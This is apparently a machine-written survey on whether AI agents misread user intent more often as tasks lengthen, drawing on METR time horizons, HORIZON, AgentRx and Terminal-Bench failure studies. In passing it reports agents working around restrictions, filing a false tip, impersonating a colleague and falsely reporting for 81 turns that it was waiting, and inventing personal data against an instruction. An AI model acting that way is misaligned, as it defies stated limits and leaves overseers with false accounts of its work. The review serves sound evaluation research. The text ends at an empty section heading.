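# Does Intent Misinterpretation Grow with Task Length in Agentic Evaluations?

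## What counts as misread intent, and what it would mean for it to grow

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through repeated actions, such as running commands or editing files, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones. An agent can fail because the work is too hard for it or because it does competent work on something the person did not want. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case of misreading from 20,574 real coding sessions. A developer with a page of trending memes asked whether it could have pagination, apparently meaning page-by-page navigation. The agent built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the reader scrolls down, and called it pagination. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent answered that there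 was no need to navigate by hand.

Page links are an ordinary feature, and there is no sign that the agent couldn't build them. The request left two designs open, and the agent picked the wrong one. Whether mistakes like this become more common as tasks get longer is an empirical question, but the answer also depends on definitions. Researchers measure length in several ways that disagree, and "more common" has at least three meanings, which can give opposite answers.

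### Basic terms

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its actions and observations in one run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) writes it as an alternating sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁ and so on, where x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, a is an action, and o is the result the agent observes. The paper describes the task separately, by a condition the final state must meet, conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take, and a budget. This separation makes failures easier to classify. An agent can aim at the wrong final condition, aim at the right one and miss, or reach it by an action that isn't permitted. The software around the model can also fail. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), calls this software the harness. It runs the model's tools, keeps its memory and handles retries. A crash in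 the harness is not evidence of how the model read the request.

A common score for agents is pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an unbiased way to estimate it for any number of attempts k. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and the score is the average over tasks. With ten attempts and four successes, pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 83%, although a single attempt succeeds only 40% of the time. An agent that makes random slips can therefore still have a high pass@3, but an agent that fills a gap in the request the same wrong way every time will fail all three attempts. If pass@3 is high on the complete request and low once a detail is missing, random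 slips are unlikely to explain the drop.

An underspecified request leaves out something that a reader needs to tell the wanted result from an unwanted one. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts the missing details into four groups: the goal ("Write the summary", without saying which summary or for whom), constraints ("Book a reasonable flight", with no budget), inputs ("Use the latest dataset"), and context ("Send the report to the team", where there are several teams). The paper uses "underspecification" more narrowly, for requests that an agent cannot fulfil without the missing detail, and uses "semantic ambiguity" for requests with several readings that each lead to a complete answer. The pagination request fits the ambiguous class better. The broader definition above covers both classes, which suits a study of misreading because a wrong guess disappoints the person either way.

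### Four kinds of failure

Misread intent is a failure in which the agent misinterprets the request and so pursues a different task from the one the person wanted. In a capability failure, the agent understands the task but cannot carry it out. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes examples that illustrate the contrast, collected for HORIZON, its benchmark of tasks at controlled lengths. A robot told to put a block in the "mismatching" bowl puts it in the bowl of the same colour, which is the wrong task done well. An agent that writes database queries keeps inventing column names that the tables do not have. It may understand exactly what the user wants to know and still never retrieve it.

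A constraint violation occurs when the agent breaks a rule that the person stated explicitly, whether it forgot, overlooked or disregarded the rule. In another HORIZON example, the agent enters a made-up name and email address in a contact form, although the instruction includes the words "do not invent personal info".

Some requests are so defective that no reader could have interpreted them as intended. Pu and colleagues, who study removing details from requests, give the example of a request for a list of users aged 18 to 34 that loses its age range. What remains is a sensible, complete request for something else. An agent that returns every user has read it correctly, but a grader who still expects the age limit will mark it wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues have a separate label for such faults, which applies only if the brief was defective from the start and the agent could not have known.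 *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assigns each fault to the component responsible, which may be the model, the harness, the environment or the grader.

Whether a request is defective depends on what a competent reader would have done with the same information, including anything the reader could have found out. Another HORIZON request asks an agent to "show churned users" without defining churn. The agent chooses users who have not logged in for 30 days, which is not the organisation's definition. A new employee would not know the definition either, but would probably ask. The request is defective if the test gives the agent nobody to ask and no document to consult, but if the agent can ask, a careful one ought to have noticed that the definition was missing.

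Misreading is harder to distinguish from inability than the definitions suggest, because working out what somebody wants is itself a skill. In 2021, Chen, Tworek and colleagues called a code-writing model "intent misaligned" only if the user would have preferred a different output and the model could both produce that output and tell that the user wanted it. Their definition excludes a model that cannot work out what the user wants. Its failure still counts as misread intent if a wrong interpretation led it to pursue the wrong task. Capability failure therefore covers only failures in which the agent understood the task correctly, and leaves out many others that a better model would avoid.

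The categories also blur because one run can contain several failures, and one failure can lead to the next. Most of the behaviours in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) began with a task that its model Claude could not complete as given. Claude then "works around a restriction instead of stopping", in Anthropic's words, quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). An annotator could call such a run a capability failure, because the agent could not do the task by permitted means. The run is also a constraint violation if the request included the restriction, and a misreading if the agent took the request to mean that finishing mattered more than the restriction did.

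Wang, Bai and colleagues, whose categories overlap by design, list the mismatching bowl under both "instruction", because the agent failed to interpret the key word, and "false assumption", because it took the task for the more usual matching one. Their "instruction" label creates a more serious problem for counting misreadings. It covers both ill-defined requests and requests that the agent only partly understood, so its total mixes the person's omissions with the agent's errors. People find these judgements hard even with separate labels. Two researchers working with Tang and colleagues independently labelled the same 100 episodes and gave matching causes in 65% of them.

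Raj and colleagues assign each run a single cause, based on its first divergence from a correct execution. The rule is workable, but it can hide a second cause of failure. If an agent misreads the request at the fifth step and would have been unable to finish the right task anyway, they count the run only as a misreading.

### Measures of task length

One way to measure a task's length is by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Time horizons use this measure to give the length of task that an agent completes at a fixed success rate, usually 50%. It puts very different kinds of work on one scale, but one can tell little from it about how many separate decisions the work involves.

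A second way to measure task length is to count the fewest steps the task requires. Wang, Bai and colleagues call this the intrinsic horizon, defined as the minimum number of effective actions an optimal policy needs. By their count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, however many attempts a particular agent makes. Chen, Wang and Qu also treat the required number of steps as a property of the task and its environment, independent of who attempts it.

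Steps taken are the easiest measure of length to count, since every trajectory records them, but they are a poor one because an agent that fails repeatedly makes its own run longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. They also describe a real run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. On a chart of failure against steps taken, this run of 98 agent actions would look like evidence that long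 tasks go wrong, even though the task was short and the failure made the run long.

Counting user turns, the messages that the person sends, has the same problem. It is often the only measure of length available in logs of real use, where nobody has timed the work or worked out the shortest route. The developer who had to ask how to reach the next page added a turn because the agent had misread an earlier one. Long conversations will therefore contain more misreadings even if length doesn't cause them.

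Human time and necessary steps avoid this circularity, because a researcher can set both before the agent starts. Neither measures how many details a request leaves unspecified. Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthen tasks in two ways, by inserting extra steps into one task and by joining several independent tasks together. Inserting a few permission checks adds steps but perhaps no new doubt about what the person wants, while joining two requests combines the unspecified details of both. Two tasks of equal length can therefore give an agent very different numbers of chances to misread intent.

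### Three meanings of "grow"

The claim that misreading grows with task length may mean that longer tasks are more likely to contain at least one misreading, that they have more misreadings per step, or that misreading causes a larger share of their failed runs.

An example with invented numbers shows how these can differ. Suppose that the request doesn't specify what the person wants at one point in a 10-step task and at four points in a 100-step task. The agent has a 5% chance of misreading the person's intent at each of these points and a 1% chance of failing at each step. These chances are independent, and any misreading or failed step makes the run fail. The chance of at least one misreading is then 5% on the short task and about 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴) on the long one. The chance of at least one execution failure rises from about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) to about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

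| Invented numbers, for illustration only | 10-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Silent points in the request | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one misreading | 5% | 18.5% |
| Expected misreadings per 100 steps | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one execution failure | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| Chance that the run fails for either reason | 14.1% | 70.2% |
| Share of failed runs that contain a misreading | 35.5% | 26.4% |
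| Share of failed runs with a misreading and no execution failure | 32.1% | 9.7% |

For the same agent, misreading nearly quadruples per task, falls by more than half per step, and shrinks relative to execution failure. The agent's error rate at each gap, meaning each point the request leaves unspecified, stays at 5%, so the whole per-task rise comes from the longer request having more gaps. If the 5% itself rose with length, for example because the agent lost track of early instructions, the agent would be getting worse at reading intent, and that would call for a different remedy from filling in the gaps.

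The last two rows differ in how they treat runs that go wrong in both ways, and this choice can determine whether misreading appears to rise or fall with task length. Suppose the long task has ten silent points instead of four, so that their number grows in proportion to the number of steps. The rate per step is then the same on both tasks, and the chance of a misreading on the long one is about 40%. The share of failed runs that contain a misreading rises with length, from 35.5% to about 51%, but the share with a misreading and nothing else falls from 32% to about 19%.

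A full-information condition, which supplies every missing detail, fixes only the runs in which misreading was the sole problem. In the original example, it would raise success on the long task from about 30% to 37%, even though the agent misreads something in more than 18% of runs. The gain can be small even when misreading is common, if the agent would have failed anyway.

The share of failed runs that involve misreading also changes as agents become more capable. If the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1% and the agent misreads as often as before, the execution failure rate on the 100-step task drops to under 10%. Misreading then appears in about 70% of failed runs, up from 26%. A share measured on one generation of models therefore does not carry over to the next. Wang, Bai and colleagues, for instance, ran variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models.

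Real errors tend to cluster, whereas the example assumes they are independent. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that in software engineering, an agent's next step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. This clustering need not change the chance that a run contains at least one error, which depends on how often errors start, but it does distort any count of wrong steps. A misreading at the fifth step can make dozens of later steps wrong, so a per-step rate should count only the steps where misreadings begin.

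## Long tasks with complete instructions: METR's time horizons and the repeated-step experiment

Researchers need requests that leave little open to interpretation to measure how much of the failure on long tasks has causes other than misreading. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has built a large collection of such tasks, and success on them falls steeply with length. Success also falls in a stricter experiment, in which models repeat one easy step and the researchers supply the plan. Agents therefore do worse on long tasks even when the request is clear, though vague requests may add to the failures.

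### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four file names is a shell script. A typical eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies faster, aiming for a thirtyfold speedup while keeping all its functionality.

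Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or the researchers' own estimate where they had no usable timing. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results as passes or failures. For each agent the researchers fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

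P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in the paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 1, so the curve predicts success in 33% of attempts at two-hour tasks and 11% at eight-hour tasks.

These tasks leave little to misread. Kwa and colleagues had people complete every task at least once to confirm that the instructions were sufficient. METR describes the tasks as "self-contained and well-specified" on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people who were timed on the tasks generally had the same instructions as the agents. This comes close to a full-information condition, although nobody wrote the tasks for that purpose.

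Agents can misread even a complete request. One task asked for "the tallest building in the world in 1972", and in one run GPT-4o looked for the tallest building that was new that year. A later model, o1-preview, considered everything built in or before 1972. An automatic scorer records GPT-4o's mistake as a failure like any other. Kwa and colleagues labeled 63 failed runs by hand, 31 from a version of GPT-4 and 32 from o1, but their categories were poor planning, faulty reasoning, giving up early, repeating failed actions and "other". They had no category for misread requests, so the labels cannot show how often misreading happened.

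### The latest figures and their limits

By March 2026 the suite had grown to about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. At that point METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, or 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. The confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction. The human times are also noisy, and METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

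The shape of the fitted curve also causes a problem, because better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite.

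*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November. The new suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Eight-hour tasks, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed nine times in ten, are therefore well within reach of current agents, and success rates now start to fall at much greater lengths.

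Outside analysts have questioned the individual horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the data to determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A study of intent misinterpretation that compared five-minute tasks with half-hour ones might therefore find little change in capability failures, while the same sixfold increase from one hour to six would bring a large change.

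### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether agents do worse on tasks with the messy features of real work. Two contractors and a researcher gave each of the longer tasks a messiness score, which counts how many of 16 such features it has. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Messier tasks tended to be longer, but agents did worse on them than length alone predicted, and each extra point lowered mean success by roughly 8.1%.

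Two of the features directly concern what the person wants. A task has the first if its instructions leave out part of how the work will be scored, making the best course of action uncertain. It has the second if an agent could meet the stated conditions and still produce something useless, and the scoring checks for this. The researchers give the example of an agent that is asked for a good small language model and might deliver one that takes a minute to produce a single token, or piece of text.

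Most of the other features make a task hard however well the agent understands it, such as scarce resources, a changing environment, real-time coordination and irreversible mistakes. The score adds all 16 features together, so the 8.1% does not measure the effect of unclear wishes alone. The researchers also chose features they expected to be difficult for the models of the time, which they acknowledge may exaggerate the overall effect.

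### One easy step, repeated

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed nearly everything a model could misunderstand. They gave the model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the model is given both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge (the dictionary), the task tests only execution.

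The main experiment used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, so they had evidently understood the task. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never corrects itself, its chance of completing t steps is p^t, which drops to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 69 steps when p is 99% and about 693 when it is 99.9%. Small gains in single-step accuracy can therefore greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete, and the paper's title refers to this effect. By the same formula, a limit of 15 steps implies a p of about 95.5%, well below the nearly perfect accuracy on the first step. So accuracy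 must have fallen along the way, and Sinha and colleagues measured the fall directly. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even when that total was already wrong, so an early error carried forward does not by itself explain the decline.

Either the growing conversation or the mistakes in it could cause such a decline. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share of errors among them, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, but models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. More errors in the history lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its earlier answers contain some.

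The effect disappeared in Qwen3's thinking models, which reason in writing before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong. Thinking also let models complete more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, whereas the models that answered directly could add no more than six. These models all date from 2025, and most agents now reason before they act, so this simple kind of self-conditioning may matter less than it did.

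A later paper, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), also found across 10,664 trajectories that success fell with length wherever the task was not trivial for the model. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, geometric decay (the p^t pattern) fitted better than a straight line or a threshold. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed. How steeply success fell depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the model.

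Self-conditioning is harder to identify in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed runs, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that failures resembling self-conditioning made up about 20% of all failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). An agent that misread the request at the outset and stuck to its reading could leave a similar record, so these percentages may include some misreadings.

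### Does the failure rate change during a run?

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of a constant failure rate to METR's data. In this model an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in every further minute of human working time. That chance is its hazard rate, and success has a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

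P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent fails at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and only 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. Ord called the evidence for a constant rate "merely suggestive" and proposed the model partly as a baseline for detecting departures from it.

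Others soon found a departure. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts how Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to the METR data, with success equal to exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard, and a lower value gives a hazard that falls with length. Hamilton's estimates for leading models lay between 0.6 and 0.9, and Ord then concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". The choice of curve makes little difference near the horizon and a great deal beyond it:

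| Predicted success, for a 50% horizon of one hour | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.75 | METR's logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2-hour task | 25% | 31% | 33% |
| 8-hour task | 0.4% | 3.7% | 11% |

The fitted curve compares different tasks, and Zhao shows that it cannot reveal how the hazard changes within any one of them. This matters because a hazard that fell during a run would count against the idea that agents gradually lose track of what the person wanted. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half, with a constant hazard on each task. It will complete 55% of one-hour tasks and 38% of two-hour tasks, although a constant hazard across the whole pool would give only 30% at two hours. The hazard seems to fall even though it stays constant within every run. Zhao proves that curves like METR's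 and Hamilton's cannot even rule out a hazard that rises during a task.

Tasks of equal length do differ this much. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Because the instructions were complete, the consistent failures more likely came from a missing skill than from a repeated misreading, so repeated failure alone is weak evidence of misreading.

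Zhao also tested whether the same opening steps are equally hard in a short task and a long one. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps both versions shared. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists the model had to consult, although for one model they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. So a longer request can cause mistakes at the start of a task even when it is just as clear. An evaluator who saw only those early mistakes could easily blame them on misreading the request.

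### Five explanations, and the one closest to misreading

At least five explanations could account for the decline, and several may be true at once. One is that long tasks offer more chances for random slips. The simplest version of this explanation assumes a fixed failure rate per minute of human time. It cannot fully explain the decline, because time horizons vary so much between kinds of work. In January 2026, METR noted that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

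Long tasks may also put models in situations unlike those they were trained on. Developers probably train them mostly on short tasks, and a long run fills the context with more of the model's own output, including its mistakes. Self-conditioning could be one example of this mismatch.

A lack of specialised knowledge could also explain some failures on long tasks. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so its long tasks are not just series of short ones, and some may depend on procedures that are hard to look up. An agent that lacked the right procedure would fail on every attempt, as GPT-5 did on a third of the tasks near its horizon.

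Agents may also fail at long tasks because they manage time and resources poorly. An agent can write a short script in one go, but an eight-hour machine-learning experiment requires it to ration time and computing power and to drop approaches that aren't working. Half of the failed o1 runs that Kwa and colleagues labelled ended because the agent gave up or submitted an answer too early.

Finally, long tasks may be less well defined and need more judgement. A one-minute coding task might be a single function with an obvious test. An eight-hour task involves design choices, and a month-long one usually requires talking to the people who will use the result. This explanation is the closest to misread intent, but it combines two problems. An agent may not know what the person would want, or it may know but be unable to tell good work from bad.

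Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models may have misjudged what the researchers would find useful, or they may have understood but had no good ideas. The same two explanations could apply to METR's earlier finding that success is lower when people judge the work as a whole than when only automatic tests score it.

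Results on the well-specified tasks show that length worsens agents' performance even when the request is clear. They cannot show how much further unclear requests would worsen it, because METR largely excluded them. As of January, the suite also had no tasks in which the agent exchanges several messages with a person, so agents had no chance to ask what was meant.

Measuring task length by human working time may also hide some of the ambiguity. On five real issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who knew the code and the organisation's priorities. They did not separate the time contractors spent learning the code from the time spent working out what the issue's author wanted. If working out the author's intent took some of that time, a request that leaves more unsaid will count as a longer task. Misreading would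 then rise with measured length even if the work itself were no greater.

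## Labelled failures: the HORIZON benchmark and 95 annotated runs

METR's scores record that an agent failed but not why, so several groups of researchers have examined the trajectories of failed runs and assigned each a cause. In the one study that gives misread intent its own label, it accounts for 13 of 170 failures. None of the groups compares the share of failures caused by misread intent on short and long tasks, so the labels don't establish whether misreading grows with task length. They do suggest that errors tend to start early in a run and surface late, which is another way length could affect failures.

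### How HORIZON lengthens a task

HORIZON, which Wang, Bai and colleagues released in April 2026, comes closest to a controlled test of length. It lengthens tasks in two ways. Depth extension adds steps that even an optimal solution must include. For example, a request to make a log file writable becomes a request to make it read-only, verify that, and then make it writable. Breadth extension combines separate tasks. For example, one web request asks what customers say about a brush from Sephora, what the shopper's latest cancelled order cost, and what the latest pending order cost.

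H* stands for a task's intrinsic horizon, its fewest necessary actions. For depth extension to level s,

H*(s) = H*(base) + Δ(s)

where Δ rises with every level. A level typically adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task and may add two or three filtering operations to a database query. For breadth extension,

H*(s) = H*₁ + H*₂ + … + H*ₛ + ε(s)

where ε counts the extra actions needed to switch between the joined tasks and keep track of them. The published curves plot success against the level s and not against H* itself, so level 3 on the web and level 3 in a database need not involve the same number of actions.

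The models were GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, although one caption in the appendix attributes the same totals to the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They failed 1,995 of 3,132 runs across four domains (web, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms). Success rates fell steeply in every domain as tasks got longer. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 93% of runs on the shortest tasks, then 41%, 26% and 7% on successively longer ones.

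### What the HORIZON labels show

A language model read the failed runs and sorted them into seven categories. Instruction failures cover requests that were ill-defined or that the agent only partly understood. Planning errors are wrong or badly ordered steps, false assumptions are beliefs the agent never checked, and environment failures occur when the surroundings change or the agent loses track of their state. The other three are catastrophic forgetting (the agent stops applying something it was told or had decided), history error accumulation (it builds on its own earlier mistakes) and memory limitation (it cannot keep or retrieve all the information it needs). In the prompt, which is on the project's website, Wang, Bai and colleagues tell the model to name a single primary cause, so a run in which a misreading led to a bad plan may be counted only as a planning error.

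The written results include the instruction category's share of failures only for operating-system tasks. In the other domains, the shares of the remaining categories limit how large it could be.

| Domain | Failed runs | Planning errors | Instruction failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating systems | 1,282 | 36.7% | 25.9% |
| Web | 582 | 74.9% | at most 7.6% |
| Databases | 53 | 79.3% | at most 13.2% |
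| Robot arms | 78 | 94.9% | at most 5.1% |

Even the 25.9% pooled instruction share on operating-system tasks is doubtful, because it must lie between the two models' shares but is higher than both. Claude's share is 23.4%, and GPT's can be at most 17.7%, since planning and memory failures account for 57.7% and 24.6% of its total. Either the pooled figure or the per-model figures must be wrong.

To check the labels, two experts independently sorted the same 40 failed runs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model judge's kappa with one human annotator was higher, at 0.84, also on 40 runs. This suggests that the judge can reproduce one person's way of separating the failure categories, but not that the boundaries between them are clear. If instruction failures were as common in that sample as among all of Claude's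 failures (16.5%), it contained about seven of them, too few to show how reliably anyone can identify them.

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks lengthen, but they publish no breakdown that would show this. The chart of causes in the main text pools all lengths, and the appendices divide the failures by domain, by model and by both together, but not by extension level. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the share of instruction failures rises, falls or stays the same. The emphasis on forgetting is also hard to reconcile with the totals. Memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions together make up 20.8% of GPT's failures, and memory limitation alone makes up 18.3%, so forgetting accounts for at most 2.5%. The same subtraction gives at most 4.4% for Claude.

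### Why HORIZON may miss vague requests

A breakdown by length would still be weak evidence about vague requests. For the web and operating-system domains, Wang, Bai and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini completed with 100% success in a baseline run, so that later failures would reflect length and not ambiguity. This removed any request the model misread in that run. They then added fully specified steps, such as extra permission checks, which lengthen a task but hardly make the request vaguer. Under the website's guidelines, new tasks should also have unambiguous solutions.

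HORIZON therefore has the same limitation as METR's suite. A low share of instruction failures in such a benchmark is not evidence that agents rarely misread ordinary requests, which may leave more unstated as tasks get larger.

Instruction failures still appear, partly because the label is so broad. In one operating-system run with this label, the agent reported the number of files instead of the required total. In a robot run with the same label, the arm moved to a fixed position without checking that the object there was the red cube. It isn't clear that either agent misunderstood what the person wanted.

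Other runs contain plausible misreadings. The agent with the Sephora request was already in an online shop, where the customer reviews presumably were. It decided that it needed to go to Sephora, tried to open a homepage, got an error page and tried again. The two questions about orders were clear, but it never answered them. In a database task, the agent had to find female clients "who are oldest and have lowest average salary". It found the district with the lowest average salary and looked for the oldest woman there. The reference answer puts age first and uses salary only to break ties. The agent got no credit, although a person could easily read the request either way.

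### Is forgetting an instruction a kind of misreading?

One of HORIZON's examples of forgetting is a shopping agent that applies the filter "Condition: New" and then, after a long series of pages, puts a renewed item in the cart. Its use of the filter shows that it initially understood the restriction. The restriction was still in its context at the end, but the agent no longer acted on it. This is a constraint violation, but it would be misread intent if the agent had thought that "new" included renewed goods.

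An agent can misread a request as soon as it sees it, but it can forget an instruction only after some time has passed. Forgetting can therefore increase with task length even when the request is complete. Repeating the instruction halfway through may help an agent that has forgotten it, but repeating an ambiguous request does not make it clearer.

It's often unclear from the trajectory which of these happened. If the agent never mentioned the rule or acted on it, a late violation could mean that it forgot the rule, never noticed it or understood it differently. HORIZON's documents are inconsistent about such cases. The definition of forgetting includes explicit instructions that the agent stops following, but the decision rule for the appendix examples checks for a broken constraint before a dropped one, so a forgotten rule goes in the instruction category. The same uncertainty affects counts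 of broken rules in real coding sessions and of goal drift (an agent's gradual departure from its original aim) in long conversations.

### A study with separate labels

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used finer categories. They labelled 170 failed runs by hand according to the first error the agent did not recover from, with separate labels for misreading the user's goal, lacking information the user had not given, and departing from instructions or an agreed plan. Three annotators who each labelled 30 of the runs reached an average kappa of 0.89, compared with 0.61 for HORIZON.

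| Setting | Median steps | Misread intent | Missing information | Departed from instructions or plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 6 of 39 | 13 of 39 | 8 of 39 |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 4 of 44 | 0 of 44 | 8 of 44 |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 10 | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 15 of 45 |
| Cloud service incidents | 3 | 0 of 42 | 8 of 42 | 10 of 42 |

The annotated runs give limited evidence that misread intent rises with length. It occurred in none of the incident runs and 15% of the retail ones, but the pattern rests on 13 runs, and the settings also differ in subject, agent design and model. The incident runs may not be the shortest, since each of their steps contains about eight smaller ones. Length is also measured in steps taken, which failures themselves increase.

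The count of 13 may be too high as well. Barke and colleagues define the label as misinterpreting the user's goal or constraints, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as forming the wrong plan "from the correct intent", which would be a planning error. Even if the count is right, it is small compared with the 52 of 170 runs in which agents misread the output of their tools.

### Early errors in 1,184 failed coding runs

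*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) records when errors happened as well as why. It covers 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, each with an instruction and a set of tests. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 89 tasks in three harnesses, and 1,184 of the runs failed.

The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the error that determined the failure came at a median of step 7. By about step 12, half of the runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a code repository at step 2. The command failed without any message, and the agent went on to build an entire website in the wrong folder. The mistake became visible only at step 23, when the version-control software reported that the folder was not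 a repository.

The most common cause of the decisive error was a false premise, meaning an unchecked assumption about the task or its environment (30.7%), followed by missing knowledge (24.0%) and neglect of an explicitly stated requirement (14.9%). There is no category for misread intent. Neglected requirements are constraint violations, and a wrong idea of the task would mostly fall under false premises, along with wrong ideas about the computer. Zhao and colleagues work through two examples, both of which concern the computer. One is the website in the wrong folder. In the other, the agent takes the message that the program `sudo` is not installed as proof that it lacks permission to do the job. So misread intent is probably well below 30.7%, but the labels don't show how far.

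A further experiment suggests why such errors last so long. Zhao and colleagues gave a second model the opening steps of a run and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. When given only the task's name, the model caught 3% of the runs that failed because of a neglected requirement. When given the core requirements, it caught 22%. For false premises the figure rose from 15% to 32%, but for failures caused by the environment it rose only from 38% to 42%. A crash is visible in the agent's behaviour, but competent work towards the wrong result looks normal to an observer who doesn't know the right one.

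### The 95 annotated runs

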